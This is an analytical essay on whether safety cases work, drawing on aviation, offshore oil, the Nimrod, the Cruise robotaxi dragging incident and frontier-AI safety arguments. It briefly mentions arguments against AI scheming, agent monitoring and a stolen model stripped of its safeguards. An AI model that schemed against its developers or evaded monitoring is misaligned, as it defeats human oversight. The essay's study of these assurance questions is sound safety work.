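Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says researchers have shown that producing a safety case free of confirmation bias is extremely difficult or even impossible. An experienced contributor to an engineering mailing list disagreed. *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* reports that some companies present the same argument for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities, which do not ask for a safety case in this sense, and to regulators that do. The contributor saw no sign of systematic bias where a safety case was required. This is one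 person's impression, but if the bias comes from wanting approval, it will affect any certification system in which the company supplies the evidence.

### Fallacies in real safety arguments

Bias affects which evidence people choose, but people can also reason badly from good evidence. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) found fallacies in three real safety cases, two for European air traffic management and one for a Swiss nuclear waste repository. They combined these with textbook fallacies to make a list for people who write and review safety arguments.

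Several items on the list would be familiar to anyone who has read an AI developer's safety documents:

- Arguing from ignorance: nobody has found a way to make the model do this, so it can't.
- Fallacious composition: every part is safe, so the whole system is.
- Pseudo-precision: the risk is 0.037%, although the inputs were guesses.
- Ignoring available counter-evidence: the Nimrod's authors had records of fuel leaks and still called leaks improbable.

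The study was small, and a system can be safe even if its safety case contains a fallacy. But all three documents came from serious organisations and were important enough to attract careful review. It would be surprising if AI companies, which have been writing safety cases for only a couple of years, did better.

Diagrams don't necessarily help. Haddon-Cave had seen charts in Goal Structuring Notation that were yards long, and warned of a "false comfort in complexity". Tim Kelly of the University of York, who did much to develop the notation, gave a similar warning in an article that the Military Aviation Authority summarises. A box in a diagram can state that the engineers have dealt with every identified hazard and refer the reader to a hazard log, when the record in the log is much messier. Kelly also thought organisations should worry when all the safety cases in a field start to look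 the same. His concern is a reason to be careful with the templates that researchers have written for frontier AI, although they are useful to a team writing its first case.

### What the evidence on effectiveness amounts to

Leveson says there is almost no evidence that safety cases work, and supporters mostly agree that the evidence is poor. *Understanding What It Means for Assurance Cases to "Work"* (Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill, 2017), funded by NASA, is one of the few attempts to collect such evidence. It identifies seven claims that people make for assurance cases, a broader term that includes safety cases. For example, people claim that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, divide responsibility more clearly, organise information better and offer an efficient route to certification.

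Habli and colleagues, whose own research depends on safety cases being useful, point out that the NASA-funded results come only from published literature and interviews with practitioners about their own work. The literature contained very little systematic testing. The interviews show that many engineers value the method, but this doesn't show that it makes systems safer, since the Nimrod's engineers were also satisfied with their safety case.

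The best-known study of Britain's offshore rules has the same limitation. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* quotes a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra, which found good support for the claim that safety cases improved how companies identified and controlled hazards. Some companies had never examined their operations so systematically before. Views were mixed on whether safety cases improved safety culture, and some companies doubted that the benefits justified the cost.

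Accident statistics cannot settle whether safety cases make systems safer. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson, who helped to develop the British offshore rules and so has a stake in them, replies that Leveson gave no source and that published North Sea data do not support the claim. Wilkinson also concedes that it is hard to separate the effect of safety cases from that of other changes, and that ordinary injury figures are a poor guide to the risk of disaster.

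Suppose an industry averaged one major disaster every 20 years before it introduced safety cases. It would then need 60 years without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen. Even if safety cases had halved the rate, the chance of going 60 years without a disaster would be only 22%. Over those 60 years, the technology, companies and regulations would also change.

There is some evidence that writing a safety case makes companies look at hazards they had neglected, but no good evidence about whether fewer people die as a result. The same is true of most other safety methods, so Habli and colleagues think researchers should ask whether, and when, safety cases are better than the alternatives.

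### Cruise: a good record and a missing hazard

The AI industry has already had an accident that tests some of these ideas. In April 2023, Cruise, the robotaxi company owned mainly by General Motors, announced that over its first million driverless miles its cars had been in 54% fewer collisions than human drivers in a comparable setting, and 73% fewer collisions with a meaningful risk of injury.

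On 2 October that year, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but ran over her and stopped. It then started to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent to investigate, and published their reports in January 2024. Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise's engineers had designed the car to pull over after a side impact. An attentive human driver would have known that something serious had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

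Pulling over was a safety measure. An analyst using STPA could have listed "pull over while someone is under the car" as an unsafe control action without any crash data. The April announcement had no bearing on this hazard. Even if none of those million miles included a dragging, the true rate could still be as high as three draggings per million miles by the 3/n rule.

The company's conduct afterwards did at least as much damage. Cruise's leaders focused on correcting news reports that their car had caused the first collision, which it hadn't. They relied on a video to show regulators what had happened, but connection problems interrupted it in some of the meetings, and staff didn't point out the dragging. Cruise's initial written report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find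 that staff had intended to deceive regulators.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. In 2024 the company agreed to a $1.5 million penalty from NHTSA. It then paid a $500,000 criminal fine under an agreement with federal prosecutors in which it admitted submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Cruise's response to the collision shows confirmation bias in an AI company under pressure. Staff gave most of their attention to the question of who caused the first collision, which had a reassuring answer, and less to what their own car did next, which had a terrible one. A safety case written by the same people would probably have had the same bias. Cruise doesn't show that safety cases fail, though, because nobody had required it to submit one for approval.

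### Will companies write good ones in time?

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research raises a related objection about frontier models in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025). Greenblatt considers safety cases that would show a very low risk of existential catastrophe, perhaps below 0.25% over the company's lifetime. If a company made 25 major releases, each could add only about 0.01%. Greenblatt doubts that companies could support such a claim if very powerful AI arrives within a few years, or that they would stop on their own if they couldn't.

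Events since then mostly support this doubt. OpenAI still treats full safety cases for training as an aspiration, and Anthropic's risk reports don't contain anything like a 0.01% limit. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in 2026, which shows that a company will sometimes stop, but two weeks is little time to develop the missing science.

Greenblatt also worries that safety cases could harm the way a company reasons, which Feakins and colleagues report as bad "epistemic effects". If staff know that the document has to conclude "safe enough", they may start to believe that conclusion, or stop raising doubts that would delay the document. Leveson's objection is the same, but here a race between companies adds pressure. Greenblatt would rather have developers concentrate on collecting evidence.

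The first part of the objection applies only to safety cases that promise near-certainty. A company can instead estimate the risk at 2% and explain why, and readers can then decide whether that is acceptable. The second part is harder to answer, because a company that publishes "2%" will face pressure to find a lower number. But collecting evidence without writing an argument doesn't remove that pressure. Somebody still has to decide that the evidence is good enough for release, and if the company doesn't publish the reasons, outsiders can't check them for mistakes.

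### When one convincing argument is enough

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen and colleagues (2025) want companies to test each model both with and without its safeguards. They see safety cases as an obstacle because a developer needs only one compelling argument, after which "testing can stop" (quoted in Feakins and colleagues).

A developer who shows that a chatbot's safeguards block nearly every dangerous request might get approval without ever measuring what the model could do if they were removed. If someone later steals the model and removes the safeguards, nobody will know how much harm it could cause. A developer who instead relies on an inability argument, which holds that the model isn't capable enough to cause serious harm, might leave the safeguards untested. If better tools make the model more capable a year later, nobody will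 know whether the safeguards work.

Letting the developer choose the argument also makes it easier for an unsafe system to pass. Suppose reviewers wrongly accept 10% of the arguments for an unsafe system. If the developer can try six arguments, and the reviewers judge each one independently, the chance that they accept at least one is 47%.

Feakins and colleagues call this a questionable reading of the Ministry of Defence's requirements, under which work on a safety case continues after release. They are right about the rules, but Bowen and colleagues are worried about what companies will do, and the Nimrod shows that a military safety case can be left on one computer while the fleet keeps flying. A better answer is to adopt Bowen and colleagues' proposal. A regulator could require both tests whatever argument the developer chooses, and the results would improve the safety case.

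### Starting before the design is finished

Kelly argued that a safety case has little value if it can no longer change the system. When engineers start one late and find a serious problem, they can redesign the system at great expense, restrict how people use it, or write what Kelly called an "apologetic safety case", which admits that something doesn't quite work and explains why that is fine. A frontier developer who finds a problem in a finished model has the same options, and retraining may take months.

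The usual reply to the charge that safety cases only justify decisions is therefore to start them earlier, which is also the main remedy that Feakins and colleagues propose for AI. This makes sense because a team that hasn't yet spent the money has less to defend, but the evidence is indirect. The Military Aviation Authority audited its own field and found that projects understood safety cases poorly, especially while buying new aircraft, and that later fixes often limited what the aircraft could do. This shows the harm of starting badly, but nobody seems to have compared similar projects that started early and late and counted the hazards that each removed.

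Starting a safety case early isn't enough to eliminate bias, because a team that writes "the model will be honest" before training begins may spend the next year defending that claim.

### Arguing by removing doubts

Another reply accepts Leveson's point about psychology and changes how teams build the case. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025), by Richard Hawkins of the stop-sign example, describes a method for avoiding confirmation bias, late safety cases and paperwork exercises. Under this method, a good case examines why the system may be unsafe. Assurance 2.0 similarly includes a search for defeaters. Both are meant to base confidence on the doubts the team has investigated and removed, rather than on the amount of favourable evidence.

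For the Nimrod, the claim would have been "a fire suppression system protects this compartment". A reviewer looking for doubts would ask whether the system is fitted, whether it works at altitude and whether fuel could burn somewhere it doesn't reach. The first question would have been enough to refute the claim, because the compartment had no such system.

An experiment from outside engineering suggests a way to reduce reviewers' bias toward evidence they agree with. In *Considering the Opposite* (1984), Lord, Lepper and Preston gave students with firm views on the death penalty two studies of whether it deters murder, one finding that it does and one finding that it doesn't. Students tended to rate the study they agreed with as better research. Telling them to be fair and unbiased did not help, but asking whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite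 result greatly reduced the bias. A developer could similarly ask reviewers whether they would have accepted a reassuring test as valid if the model had failed it.

The students in the experiment had nothing to lose by raising doubts, unlike managers with a launch date to meet. People who believe a system is "safe anyway" can also list only doubts that are easy to remove. The experiment supports asking the question, but it doesn't show that companies will ask it honestly, so someone outside the company should probably ask it too.

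### Challenge from outside

Wilkinson thinks Leveson's paper neglects the most important safeguard, a skilled regulator who challenges the safety case. Kelly likewise wrote that safety cases require skill in both building an argument and attacking it, and that organisations often overlook the second.

Outside review is better supported by evidence than the other replies, at least as a way to find faults. The outside reviews of Google DeepMind's scheming argument and OpenAI's agent monitoring both found faults that the companies' own processes had missed or not addressed.

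The Nimrod safety case also had an independent adviser, who signed it without reading it. Formal independence helps very little if the reviewer has no time, access or reason to object. A company can test its reviewers with little effort by planting a few serious errors in a draft safety case and counting how many they find. If they miss an error as serious as a claim about a fire suppression system that doesn't exist, their signature on the final version is no evidence that the safety case is sound.

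### What would replace them?

Critics who want to abandon safety cases have to say what regulators should use instead. One option is detailed rules for each kind of product. Wilkinson replies that rules have the same weakness, because they also rest on an unproven claim that companies that follow them will be safe. According to Wilkinson, Leveson compares safety cases with the way the US Navy manages its nuclear submarines. Wilkinson finds the comparison unhelpful for oil platforms, because one organisation runs a few similar submarines, while many companies run platforms that differ widely.

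Frontier models fall in between. A handful of companies build them by broadly similar methods, so a regulator could write common rules about testing, record-keeping and incident reports. But a rule about a particular safeguard might be out of date within a year. Lord Cullen wanted both rules and safety cases for offshore oil, and Britain and Australia adopted both. That looks sensible for AI too. Rules can set minimum requirements for every developer, such as testing with and without safeguards, while a safety case can cover what is new about a particular model.

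STPA, the method Leveson prefers, can be used alongside safety cases. It identifies hazards but doesn't establish whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so its results still have to go into some argument for or against release.

Researchers could learn much more about the effects of safety cases. Habli and colleagues want them to study how safety cases change what engineers do, and to test competing explanations, including ones unflattering to safety cases. One explanation they suggest is that a safety case might work mainly by making engineers understand their own system better. If so, a company that has a language model write its safety case could lose most of the benefit, even if the document is better.

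A developer could record each time that work on a safety case changed the model, the safeguards or the release date. Some entries would be trivial, and a few changes might have happened anyway. But if the record is still empty after several releases, the safety cases probably only justify decisions the developer had already made.
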